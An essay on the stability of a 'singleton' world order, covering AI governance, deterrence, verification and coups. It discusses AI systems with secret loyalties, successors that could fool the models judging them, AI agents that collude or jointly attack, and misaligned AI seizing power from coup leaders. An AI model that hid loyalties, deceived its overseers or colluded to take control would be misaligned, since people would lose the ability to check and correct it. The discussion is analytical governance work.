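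This should work well against random errors. If each of 101 judges independently had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. It helps much less against an error that all the judges share. Davidson and his co-authors worry about one such error, a secret loyalty, in which someone trains an AI system to serve them while it appears to serve its owner. Every fresh copy would have the same loyalty, and exact storage would preserve it as faithfully as the official aims. Tools for reading an AI system's thoughts might reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues think such tools will more likely than not become good enough for an institution willing to pay for them, though the research this depends on is unfinished.

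### Decay, interpretation and learning

Even if every official stayed loyal, the organisation could become worse at its work. Hanson has argued on *Overcoming Bias* that large, complicated systems tend to rot. Programmers adapt a big piece of software to new needs until the accumulated changes make it too difficult to change further, and then somebody writes a replacement from scratch. Firms decline in a similar way, and newer firms take their customers. A world government could decay too, but it would have no competitor to replace it.

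The last years of the Soviet Union show how this can happen even when a government's leader sees the problem. Guriev's *Gorbachev vs. Deng* reviews the historian Chris Miller's account of Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at economic reform. Gorbachev had studied China's reforms and understood them well, but the agricultural and industrial lobbies blocked his own. Replacing every official each night with a fresh copy would not remove this kind of resistance if the copies had to honour existing subsidies and exemptions. A singleton could rebuild its departments from scratch every few decades, but it would need a way to overrule the departments that objected.

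Hanson's argument is stronger against a singleton's usefulness than against its survival. A decayed state usually falls because somebody else can take over. Without rivals, a singleton might remain in power for thousands of years while becoming steadily worse at collecting taxes or recognising imitators. Selection inside it could then resume even though its constitution was still in force. Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, the dispute was unsettled enough that the writer Holden Karnofsky called his own case for very stable societies "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He also noted that *Overcoming Bias* had criticised it.

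The meaning of a fixed text can also change in practice. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution has protected Americans from unreasonable searches since 1791. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search, but in 1967, with the text unchanged, it ruled that listening in on a public telephone was. A singleton with a law protecting "conscious agents" would have to decide far harder cases, such as a mind that is conscious for one second in every hour, or two minds that share half their parts.

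A stored judge would be better than a text at such questions, but it would first have to learn what had happened since its creation. After 1,000 years, it might have to learn so much that it would no longer be the same judge in any useful sense. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some arguments might reliably change the judges' values or cause the judges to disagree. If a singleton considered this risk serious enough, it could refuse to consider those arguments, or stop research in philosophy altogether. It could even halt technological development and all social change to prevent new cases from arising.

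This would make the singleton more stable for a while, but it would also stop learning about things that could destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a civilisation that froze its technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Ignorance could do harm much sooner. If the singleton had the wrong theory of consciousness when it stopped philosophical research, it might spend a million years subsidising machines that aren't conscious. It could leave some questions open and fix only the procedure for answering them, such as voting, but then voters might change its aims.

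### Ruling at a distance

Distance makes enforcement slow, because no signal can travel faster than light. An order takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. If a colony 100 light years away rebelled, the news would take 100 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take another 200 to arrive. If the colony's industry doubled every ten years, it could grow about a billionfold in those 300 years, provided it had the materials. That growth rate is invented, but it is not extreme for machines that build machines.

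Obedience to the law would therefore have to be built into the colonists themselves, and Bostrom proposes doing this for every colonist before large-scale settlement begins. He adds that the required level of verification should rise as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero.

Verification must improve fast enough that each new colony's chance of defecting falls faster than the number of new colonies grows. Suppose the singleton founds one colony in the first generation and doubles the number of new colonies each generation. After 20 generations it has founded about a million colonies. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the singleton should expect about one defector. If the chance instead starts at one in a million and halves each generation, the expected total number of defectors still rises without limit, though extremely slowly. If the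 chance falls to a third of its previous value each generation, the expected total never exceeds 3 in a million.

A singleton could survive one defector if the defector's neighbours remain loyal and can contain it. The danger is greater at the edge of settled space, where a defector could skip the inspections that slow loyal colonies and reach the next star first. That would restart the race described in Hanson's model of space colonisation.

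The singleton can reduce these problems by staying small. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring solar systems and stay in contact, with delays of several years. If it spread further, separated branches could carry the same rules for settling differences when they met again. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach of one another, and a singleton that controlled such a group would never again meet an outside rival. Before then, it might meet an equally powerful alien civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent order, though probably not for billions of years.

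The singleton would have plenty of time to prepare, since the Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. But it would have to stop everyone else from leaving while it waited, because a single unauthorised launch could eventually produce a rival. It also could never test a probe's loyalty for as long as that loyalty had to last, so it would have to infer a million years of obedience from inspections and much shorter simulations.

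### Which form would last longest

A single AI system would be the least exposed to death, elite splits and revolt. Its worst weakness would be a fault shared by all its copies, such as a mistaken aim, a secret loyalty or a security gap. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. Upgrades would also be dangerous, because the old model would have to judge a successor that might be able to fool it.

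A human-led world state would still have most of the old problems of government, above all succession. Elections let rulers change without a civil war, but they work less well when voters know little about what their government does. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that voters would know even less about a world government, and that people could not escape its policies by moving abroad. A world government could also become authoritarian. If AI systems ran its army and police, a faction that gained control of them would not have to persuade any soldiers to follow it.

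Such a state could be more stable if AI systems guarded only a few rules, such as regular elections and a ban on private armies, and left everything else to voters. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those its founders endorse. It is hard to decide whether the protection of eudaemonic agents should be one of the guarded rules. If it is left to voters, a majority that profits from the productive agents may repeal it, but guarding it would bind everyone who comes later to the founders' understanding of a good life.

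A self-enforcing code has no ruler to die and no capital for a faction to seize. It would also suit distant colonies better than a central government, because neighbours could enforce it without waiting for orders. But it lasts only while its followers agree on what it requires and can detect cheating. A new way to hide AI systems could make cheating worthwhile everywhere at once, and no one would have the authority to amend the code in response. Some religious codes have survived for thousands of years while their followers split into rival groups, each claiming to follow the original. If that happened to a singleton made of shared rules, its factions might compete as separate powers while still honouring the same founding text.

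## Recognising a bad singleton, an incomplete one and a failed attempt

If a singleton had bad aims and became as stable as Bostrom thinks possible, nobody could correct it later, because the defences that let it last would also protect its mistakes. A singleton with good aims could still leave competitors outside its control, and an attempt to create a singleton could fail and start a war. In each case, people can do much more about the problem if they notice it early.

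### Corrections that depend on other states

Any government can turn bad, but if a singleton does, a whole civilisation turns bad with it. Bostrom lists five ways in which other states limit the harm done by one bad state: they can overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants, supply it with technology and give its people an example to follow. Under a singleton, there are no other states to do any of this.

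Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies inside it. The table compares what each correction has done in the past with what variety within a singleton could replace.

| Correction | Past case | With varied societies inside a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake a failing state | The Soviet economy fell behind the West's in the 1970s and 1980s | A badly run region can fall behind, but the central government cannot |
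| Other states intervene | Vietnam's invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979 | The centre can intervene in a region, but no region can intervene at the centre |
| People leave | More than 2.5 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 | People can change regions, but cannot escape laws that apply everywhere |
| Technology arrives from elsewhere | Japan imported Western industrial methods after 1868 | Regions can borrow from each other, unless the centre bans a technology |
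| Other societies set an example | East Germans watched West German television | This works for anything that regions decide for themselves |

Internal variety therefore protects well against regional mistakes but poorly against the centre's own, because the centre has to be willing to learn from the regions. A region strong enough to force the centre to change would threaten its supremacy, and the world would then no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

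China's farm reforms show how much depends on that willingness. In 1961 Anhui province let households farm their own plots to relieve a famine. Harvests improved, but Mao ended the policy the next year. In 1978, after his death, farmers in an Anhui village secretly divided their collective's land among households. This time the government tolerated the experiment, and within about five years extended household farming to most of the country.

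A singleton's founders would have to protect regional differences before anything went wrong, because a bad singleton would have good reason to abolish those differences. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that the rulers of a worldwide totalitarian regime could safely forbid all change, and that this is easier than working out which changes endanger them. An early sign of trouble would be a central ban on a regional practice that harms nobody outside the region.

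### Where bad aims come from

An AI system that wins a race could have unintended aims and traits, including some it acquired in the race. Its good behaviour under observation would prove little, so a more useful test is whether people can manage without it. Once a year, overseers could disconnect the system in one region and run the courts, hospitals and power grid for a week with people and older software. If this failed, or if officials kept postponing the exercise, people would have lost much of their control, whatever the system's aims were. They could still rebuild the missing skills and take back some of the system's tasks, but they might have no remedy left once it controlled the weapons and the chip factories.

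A small group could also take power, and Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups identifies three conditions that would make this easier. The head of a government or company might have a workforce of AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI with abilities useful in a coup, such as planning and cyber attacks. A coup could create a singleton only if it happened in a country or company with a decisive strategic advantage.

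The warning signs are changes in who may instruct and inspect the AI systems, such as a rule that military AI must obey one office, an auditor losing access, or a leader's staff using a more capable model than the legislature and courts can. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. These measures have to be in place before a coup. Caplan argues similarly on Econlib that if future totalitarian rulers could learn how to prolong their power indefinitely, the danger would be among the most important to stop before it starts.

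A coup would also increase the danger from misaligned AI. Its leaders would have to give AI systems enough power to defeat everyone else, and could not easily ask the people they were deceiving to help check those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they might take power from the coup's leaders.

Uploads might be easier to oppress than people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime could reset a simulated society to a moment before the regime began to lose control, leaving the rebels with no memory of what had nearly worked. Other technologies could help either side. For example, reliable lie detection would let rival groups prove their honesty to each other, but it would also let a regime dismiss every official who did not believe in its ideology. If officials have to answer questions about loyalty while rulers never have to answer questions about abuse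 of power, the technology is protecting the rulers.

Well-meaning founders could also make a mistake permanent. In 1948 the Soviet government adopted the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and suppressed genetics. Soviet biologists could restore genetics in the mid-1960s partly because geneticists abroad had continued their research. A singleton that imposed a false theory everywhere would have no foreign laboratories to learn from.

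The founders of a singleton might be especially likely to make such mistakes if they acted in alarm. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that believed only great sacrifices could avert a grave danger to the world. On Econlib, he argues that few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that countries which "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is too simple, since the governments of South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land and directed investment while their countries grew rich. But his warning applies to a government that nobody could replace. He thinks exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government that turns out to be the greater threat.

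Emergency powers without an end date would therefore be a bad sign, as would a law that bans research into whether the emergency is real. A singleton could make its rules expire unless voters renewed them. For each rule where it was safe to do so, it could also exempt one region and compare the results after ten years. Exempting a region from a ban on self-copying AI would not be safe, because the systems could spread from there to other regions.

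### Control with gaps

The argument for a singleton assumes that no outsider can compete with it. Assadi notes that it is much easier to imagine nearly all countries joining a world government voluntarily than all of them. If some stayed out, the members would bear the burden of protecting eudaemonic agents while selection continued among the states outside. Like the defector considered earlier, a small outsider that grew a few percentage points faster would take decades to become a serious rival.

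Hidden AI systems could multiply much faster, but only if they could get computers. Inspectors could keep accounts of AI chips, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories have made 100 million chips, inspectors can find 97 million and about 2 million should have worn out. That leaves about 1 million missing. If the estimate of worn-out chips is accurate to within half a million, a gap this large is a clear warning. Inspectors couldn't distinguish a gap of 100,000 from an error in the estimate, although that many chips could fill a very large data centre.

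Inspectors also have to trust their instruments, and Assadi describes a contest that shows how hard this is. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look harmless to expert judges but contain malicious code. In 2015 the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, set a problem about two countries that had agreed to dismantle warheads. A program would compare each object's measurements with those of a trusted reference object and output only yes or no, to keep the warhead design secret. The winner's program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a weapon. A country could have used it to take credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

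A program that certified the deletion of banned AI systems could hide a similar trick. Assadi reports that the researcher Lennart Heim suggested the winning method might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does. But people who relied on such a proof could still misunderstand what it guaranteed.

Even honest accounts from distant colonies would be years out of date when they reached the centre.

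If the centre finds a gap while it is small, it can offer outside states better terms or trace the missing chips. It could also suspend its taxes on productive agents until it knew how large the gap was. This would keep it from falling behind, but it would harm the eudaemonic agents the centre was meant to protect. If the centre did nothing, it could end up with the drawbacks of a singleton and few of the benefits.

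Using force to bring the remaining states into an incomplete singleton would be dangerous if they had nuclear weapons, which give even North Korea leverage over much richer countries.

### Attempts that start a war or speed up the race

Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky while its opponents still have significant power, and that trying to prevent one can also be costly and risky.

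War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so they would often do better to agree on a division that reflects who would probably win. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, says that even rational governments may fail to do this because they have different information or cannot bind themselves to an agreement.

In an invented example, two powers dispute resources worth 100 units. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the first power and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if each privately believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 55, and no division satisfies both.

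Secrecy about AI makes such misjudgements likely. Assadi points out that the United States might be unable to prove its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack without weakening that ability. A laboratory would have a similar problem if it had to show rivals how its unreleased model worked in order to prove how capable the model was. Cryptographers may one day find ways to reveal only the facts that matter in a negotiation.

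Binding promises are harder to make here than in most disputes, because no one could challenge a successful singleton. Suppose the second power has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 5 per cent chance in a year. War today is worth 30 units to it. In a year, it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so the first power could take everything without a fight. Even if the first power offers 50 units today, the second has reason to attack unless something will stop the first from taking them back.

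Assadi discusses two ways to make promises more binding. Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed that countries that sign a climate treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. This could help with ordinary treaties, but no deposit would deter a state that was about to control the whole world, including whoever held the money. Rivals might instead jointly build machines that enforced their agreement automatically. Each would then have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the code, and the contest over warheads shows how difficult that is.

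An attempt could also fail without causing a war but still speed up the AI race. Governments that had seen one power try to dominate them would trust its later offers less and spend more on their own AI. Dasdan cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about governing such weapons. This is weak evidence about peacetime, since the two countries were already fighting for high stakes.

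Rivals would probably prepare before they attacked. They might move data centres underground, call their scientists home, stop answering on incident channels or put missile forces on alert. At that stage the leading power could halt whatever had alarmed them and let them verify the halt. It could also give them some control that it could not withdraw, such as physical custody of chips its project needed. If negotiations still failed, both sides would need the incident channels more than before.

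### When an attempt would lower the risk

A simple calculation shows how these dangers combine. Let q be the chance that unchecked selection ends badly, s the chance that an attempt to create a singleton succeeds, b the chance that a successful singleton is bad, and w the chance that a failed attempt causes a catastrophe. If a failed attempt causes no catastrophe, selection continues as before. The risk with an attempt is

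sb + (1 − s)(w + (1 − w)q)

Without an attempt the risk is q, so the attempt lowers the risk only if

b < q − w(1 − q)(1 − s)/s

With the invented values q = 0.3, s = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the limit on b is 0.3 − 0.07, or 0.23. If 1 successful singleton in 10 would be bad, the attempt reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 23.5 per cent. If 4 in 10 would be bad, the attempt raises the risk to 38.5 per cent.

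The table gives the highest acceptable b for other values. "None" means the attempt would raise the risk even if the singleton were certain to be good.

| Selection ends badly (q) | Failure is catastrophic (w) | Limit on b if s = 0.2 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | None | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | None | 0.09 | 0.25 |
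| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The limit is never higher than q, so people who think selection is probably harmless should accept very little risk of a bad singleton. The chance of success matters most when it is low. With q at 0.3 and w at 0.1, an attempt with less than about a 19 per cent chance of success raises the risk however good its aims are, so a project that weak should not try.

Nobody has a good estimate of b. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, guessed that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be "far less than 50%", which could be above or below 23 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent includes the chance that a world government forms at all, so it is not an estimate of b. It would imply a b of 25 per cent if he put that chance at 20 per cent, and a b of 10 per cent if he put it at 50 per cent.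 80,000 Hours considers 5 per cent much too high for totalitarianism that never ends, but Caplan's figure is for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years. All three sources consider only totalitarianism, and a full estimate of b would also have to include well-meant mistakes and AI systems with the wrong aims.

### Outcomes that are not equally bad

The calculation treats all bad outcomes as equally bad, which could be badly wrong in either direction. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls an oppressive regime a "dark age" if it leaves humanity's chances intact when it ends, and an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of those chances, for instance by making extinction or collapse more likely than recovery. A lasting tyranny might be worse than extinction if it kept billions of people in misery, while Bostrom's economy without consciousness would contain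 nobody who could suffer.

If a bad singleton is k times as bad as the other outcomes, the limit on b must be divided by k. With the values in the first example, the limit falls from 0.23 to about 0.12 if k is 2, and rises to 0.46 if k is 0.5. A person's view of how bad tyranny is can therefore matter as much as their view of how likely it is.

The formula also leaves out incomplete control. If 1 in 10 singletons with good aims still failed to prevent the damage from selection, the limit on b would fall from 0.23 to 0.14. It would fall by the same amount if every singleton with good aims worked but a failed attempt sped up the race and raised q from 0.3 to 0.4. If both happened, the limit would be about 0.04.

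Other benefits of a singleton would raise the limit on b. The forum post *Singleton* argues that a single world government would reduce most of the large threats to humanity, including nuclear war and pandemics, with the important exception that it might itself become tyrannical. If those threats brought the total risk without a singleton to 0.4, and a good singleton removed all of it, the limit would rise from 0.23 to 0.34.

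Timing also matters, because the formula compares an attempt now with no attempt ever. If b is 0.3 today, an attempt now would raise the risk from 30 per cent to 33.5. Now suppose that ten years of work on checking AI systems' aims and sharing control would reduce b to 0.1, and that 5 of the 30 percentage points of risk from selection fall within those ten years. Waiting and then trying would reduce the total risk to about 26 per cent. The delay would be a mistake if most of the danger from selection came in the first few years, or if a project with worse aims formed a singleton first.

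## Comparing arrangements that stop short of a singleton

Even if people reject or postpone a singleton, several top-level powers might still restrain selection together while remaining separate. To replace a singleton, their arrangement would have to stop a power that sacrifices its values from growing at the expense of one that does not. Preventing war is not enough, because in the example of the two blocs, the bloc that protects valued traits falls behind even in peacetime.

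### A coalition of AI systems

Hendrycks models his AI Leviathan on how human groups deal with bullies. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and chooses his mates. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people mostly avoid this because the weaker members of a group band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons make resistance easier, since a small person with a gun is a match for a large one. In Hendrycks's version, AI systems with different aims would pool their power against any system that tried to exploit the others or seize control. The coalition would also include people who agreed to let it represent them. Hendrycks wants developers to build the means for such cooperation early, because unsafe designs are hard to remove later. For example, engineers have been patching the internet for decades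 because its designers did not plan for security.

The coalition works only while no member outweighs the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one member starts with 10 per cent of all resources and grows by 20 per cent a year while the others grow by 16 per cent. It would need about 65 years to match the others combined. But the others may not all be willing to fight. If they commit only half their resources, the fast-growing member can resist them once it owns a third of all resources, after about 44 years. If they commit a quarter, it needs only a fifth, which takes about 24 years.

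The coalition would therefore have to act against a member that had so far only grown. The groups Boehm described act against bullies, and a member that works hard, saves and copies itself is not bullying anyone. The Leviathan Hendrycks proposes could prevent theft and coups, which are among Bostrom's reasons for distrusting an unregulated market, but it would not pass the test. It could pass if its members agreed to tax or cap growth, though many of them would be voting to restrain themselves.

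To keep the coalition from colluding against people, Hendrycks suggests a relationship like that between coral and algae, in which the coral shelters the algae and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make. Developers might imitate this by making AI systems depend on people to spread, though he concedes that selection would favour systems that got round the dependence. The agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face have shown that AI systems can cooperate without permission, which makes a Leviathan more feasible but also makes collusion more likely.

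Wu is more hopeful about rivalry between powerful AI systems. If one tried to exterminate humanity, another might intervene because the extermination would benefit its rival more than itself. That could save lives, but an AI system that protects people only to hold back a rival has no reason to spend resources on friendship or music, and would let them disappear if doing so helped it compete.

### Deterrence between states

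*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that states might restrain one another through fear of sabotage. It calls this mechanism Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an arrangement based on deterrence. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm even a nuclear power, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. They would therefore spy on its AI projects and disable any that came too close to superintelligence, first by hacking and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to seek sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors.

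In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such projects are easy to disrupt at present. The projects need chips from a fragile supply chain and enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. To make the standoff safer, states would agree on which steps provoke which responses, let rivals verify what their data centres are doing, and build the centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

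Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja, who compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, use this difference to answer some of the criticisms in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. One criticism is that it may be impossible to tell who carried out a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would be responsible.

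Other criticisms are harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would be a clear enough line, and that vague lines can also deter. The United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. But the same vagueness might protect an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left room for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was too dangerous.

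States also have to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing than they expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state makes a real bid for dominance in 1 year out of 50. Its rival's spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other years. Slightly more than half of all alarms would then be false, and any of these false alarms could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM's inspections would improve it. This is a fair reply if states accept the inspections before the first false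 alarm.

Even with good information, states may have little time to act. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's proposed treaty, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines if necessary.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage gives a state enough reason to stop its project. Stopping would lose the state roughly as much as sabotage would, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would take resources away from research, and so would at least slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds it plausible that deterrence would slow progress, but not that it would stop it for good. It adds that if projects became resistant to hacking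 and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, so deterrence could become more dangerous the longer it lasted.

Deterrence would fail the test even if it worked perfectly. A country could replace most of its conscious workers with unconscious software and outgrow its neighbours for decades without ever attempting a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues address shifts in economic power and the gradual erosion of human control separately, under competitiveness, which covers how a state can strengthen itself through AI. Their strategy for those problems leaves in place the competition that Bostrom fears. The standoff is also meant to last only some years, until states can build something more stable, but the slower of the two blocs takes 65 years to fall to a tenth of the total.

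Deterrence could still help that bloc survive. If the bloc can disable any project that threatens to dominate it, a much larger rival may be unable to take what the bloc already has. But the rival could claim most of the resources that nobody owns yet.

A different approach would make AI projects hard to destroy instead of keeping them vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI through resilience, so that attacks achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

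Resilience could also affect which power grows faster. The research organisation RAND suggests that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are even modestly better at managing risk. In the two-bloc example, a disaster that destroyed half of the faster bloc's output about once every 20 years would cancel its advantage, if the slower bloc had no such disasters. This is an objection to the assumption that careful powers always fall behind. But the benefit comes from care about accidents, and a country could be extremely resilient while leaving no room for play or consciousness.

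### A bargained merger

AI systems with different aims could also avoid a fight by merging. They would jointly build a successor that pursued all their aims, weighting each system's aims in proportion to that system's strength, and then hand over their resources to it.

The formula for combining the aims matters. Suppose that one system wants to fill the world with factories and another wants to fill it with worthwhile lives, that their strengths are 60 and 40, and that each values every unit of resources equally. If x is the share that goes to factories, a weighted sum of the two aims is

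0.6x + 0.4(1 − x)

This is largest when x is 1, so the weaker system would get nothing. A weighted version of the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution multiplies the aims instead. If neither side gets anything without a deal, it maximises

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

which gives x = 0.6, and the weaker system keeps its 40 per cent.

Such a merger would pass the test among those who joined it, because their shares would no longer depend on how fast each could grow. The successor could expand as fast as any competitor and still be committed to devoting 40 per cent of what it gained to worthwhile lives. Human states have made similar bargains. When Scotland and England united in 1707, Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons and guarantees for its courts and church, both of which still exist.

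It is less clear why a system that expects to win would accept a share based on its present strength. The faster-growing of the two blocs starts with half of everything but can expect 90 per cent in 65 years. If continued rivalry would waste 30 per cent of what the two would otherwise own by then, refusing to merge would leave the faster bloc with 63 per cent of that total and the slower one with 7 per cent. Both would therefore gain from a merger that gives the faster bloc between 63 and 93 per cent. An even split is outside that range, so the slower bloc could get one only if its rival was impatient or feared losing a war.

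Each party would also have to be sure that the successor had no hidden preference for the other, which is a harder version of the problem of checking warhead-verification software. Weights based on strength would make permanent the effects of selection up to the merger. People who held 1 per cent of the power at that point would get 1 per cent of the future, and only if an AI system represented them.

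Bostrom describes a way to reach a similar arrangement through war. Rival coalitions would bid for agents that had not yet chosen a side, and eudaemonic agents might get good terms at that stage. If members' commitments were permanent, the terms would hold forever.

He regards the war as a wasteful detour. It would use up resources on weapons, kill many of those involved and prevent useful cooperation, and he has to assume that nobody would use a weapon that destroys all intelligent life. He thinks the winning alliance would already be a kind of singleton, because it could enforce basic laws on its members. A negotiated merger would also be one if it included everyone able to compete. If it left out a strong rival, selection would continue between that rival and the merged system.

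### Parallel national control

Countries could keep AI in the breeder scenario without merging their regulatory powers. Each government would decide who may copy, modify or release AI systems on its territory, keep records of which systems descend from which, and shut down unlicensed copies. Müller and colleagues recommend much the same controls, but this arrangement would have no central authority above the national ones. Medicines are already regulated in roughly this way. American and European regulators each approve drugs for their own markets, and neither can overrule the other.

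A country could start selecting AI systems for their traits immediately, and different countries would probably select for different traits. That would preserve some of the variety that Boudry sees as protection against one selfish type taking over everywhere.

Controls of uneven quality would let some systems escape, however. To take invented figures, if 30 countries had enough computing power to host self-copying systems, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a line of them escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 26 per cent a year and 95 per cent over ten years. An escape need not be a disaster if the other 29 countries can keep the line off their own computers.

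Competition between the countries is a more serious weakness. A government that controls every copy still has to choose what to breed for, and one that breeds for output alone will tend to outgrow one that also protects conscious work. Others may then adopt its criteria. People in every country would still control reproduction, but they would increasingly select for output because of competition.

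Trade rules could remove part of the advantage of sacrificing eudaemonic agents. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods into the European Union now have to pay for the carbon emitted in making them, so foreign producers gain less by polluting freely. Countries that protected eudaemonic agents could likewise tax imports made by kinds of AI system that they restricted at home. In the two-bloc example, sacrificing those agents adds four percentage points to growth, so it would no longer be worthwhile if the loss of trade took away more than four points. A bloc with half of the world economy might be able to impose a loss that large, but a bloc with a tenth probably could not. The tax would also fail against a rival whose machines could make everything it needed.

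### How much of a singleton it takes

None of the four passes the test as it stands unless everyone who matters joins. The table shows what each would need.

| Arrangement | What it restrains | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Leviathan | Theft and seizures of power by one system | A tax or limit on members' growth |
| Deterrence | One state's bid for superintelligence | Penalties for ordinary growth that sacrifices valued traits |
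| Bargained merger | Competition among those who merge | Every rival strong enough to compete |
| Parallel national control | Uncontrolled copying inside each country | Common rules on what to breed for, and penalties for states that refuse |

These additions resemble the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. A coalition that taxes growth needs to know what every member owns and be able to collect from the strongest. Countries that enforce common breeding rules need to be able to overcome a state that refuses. An arrangement can have such powers over one subject and lack them over others, so the difference between these arrangements and a singleton is a matter of degree.

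The European Union is an intermediate case. Its members remain separate states, but the European Commission can forbid them to give their companies unfair advantages. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect about 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland went to court to avoid collecting it, but lost in 2024. A similar rule against giving up eudaemonic life to gain an advantage would bring an arrangement much closer to passing the test. But the United States and China would be harder to overrule than Ireland, a small country with much to lose by leaving the EU.

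### A body limited to AI

The narrowest candidate is an international body with supreme authority over AI and nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues close with a proposal that moves toward such a body. They would eventually allow AI systems to design their successors, but slowly and under the supervision of several states. The treaties discussed earlier would create broader versions of this body.

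Such a body could require every country to trace and remove self-copying systems, which are the clearest case for common rules. Its authority would probably extend into space as well, because a probe that navigates between stars and builds copies of itself needs AI. By licensing self-copying AI, the body would also decide who may settle unclaimed territory, which is one of a singleton's powers.

It would be less complete on Earth. Powers can also gain by making people work longer or by cutting spending on art and parks, and a body limited to AI could not forbid that. Suppose that three of the four percentage points of extra growth in the two-bloc example come from AI and one comes from other sacrifices. If the body removed the three that come from AI, the protecting bloc would grow by 19 per cent a year against 20, and would take about 263 years instead of 65 to fall to a tenth of the total.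 That might be long enough for growth to end or for the other bloc to change its mind, but it would not protect valued traits permanently.

The limit would also constrain the body less as AI systems did more of the world's work. Rules about AI systems would leave most of the economy alone if those systems did a tenth of the work, but if they did nearly all of it, a body that decided which systems could multiply and what they could own would be setting economic policy for the whole world. It would also have to decide whether its authority covered uploads, since they are the agents that Bostrom was mainly concerned about.

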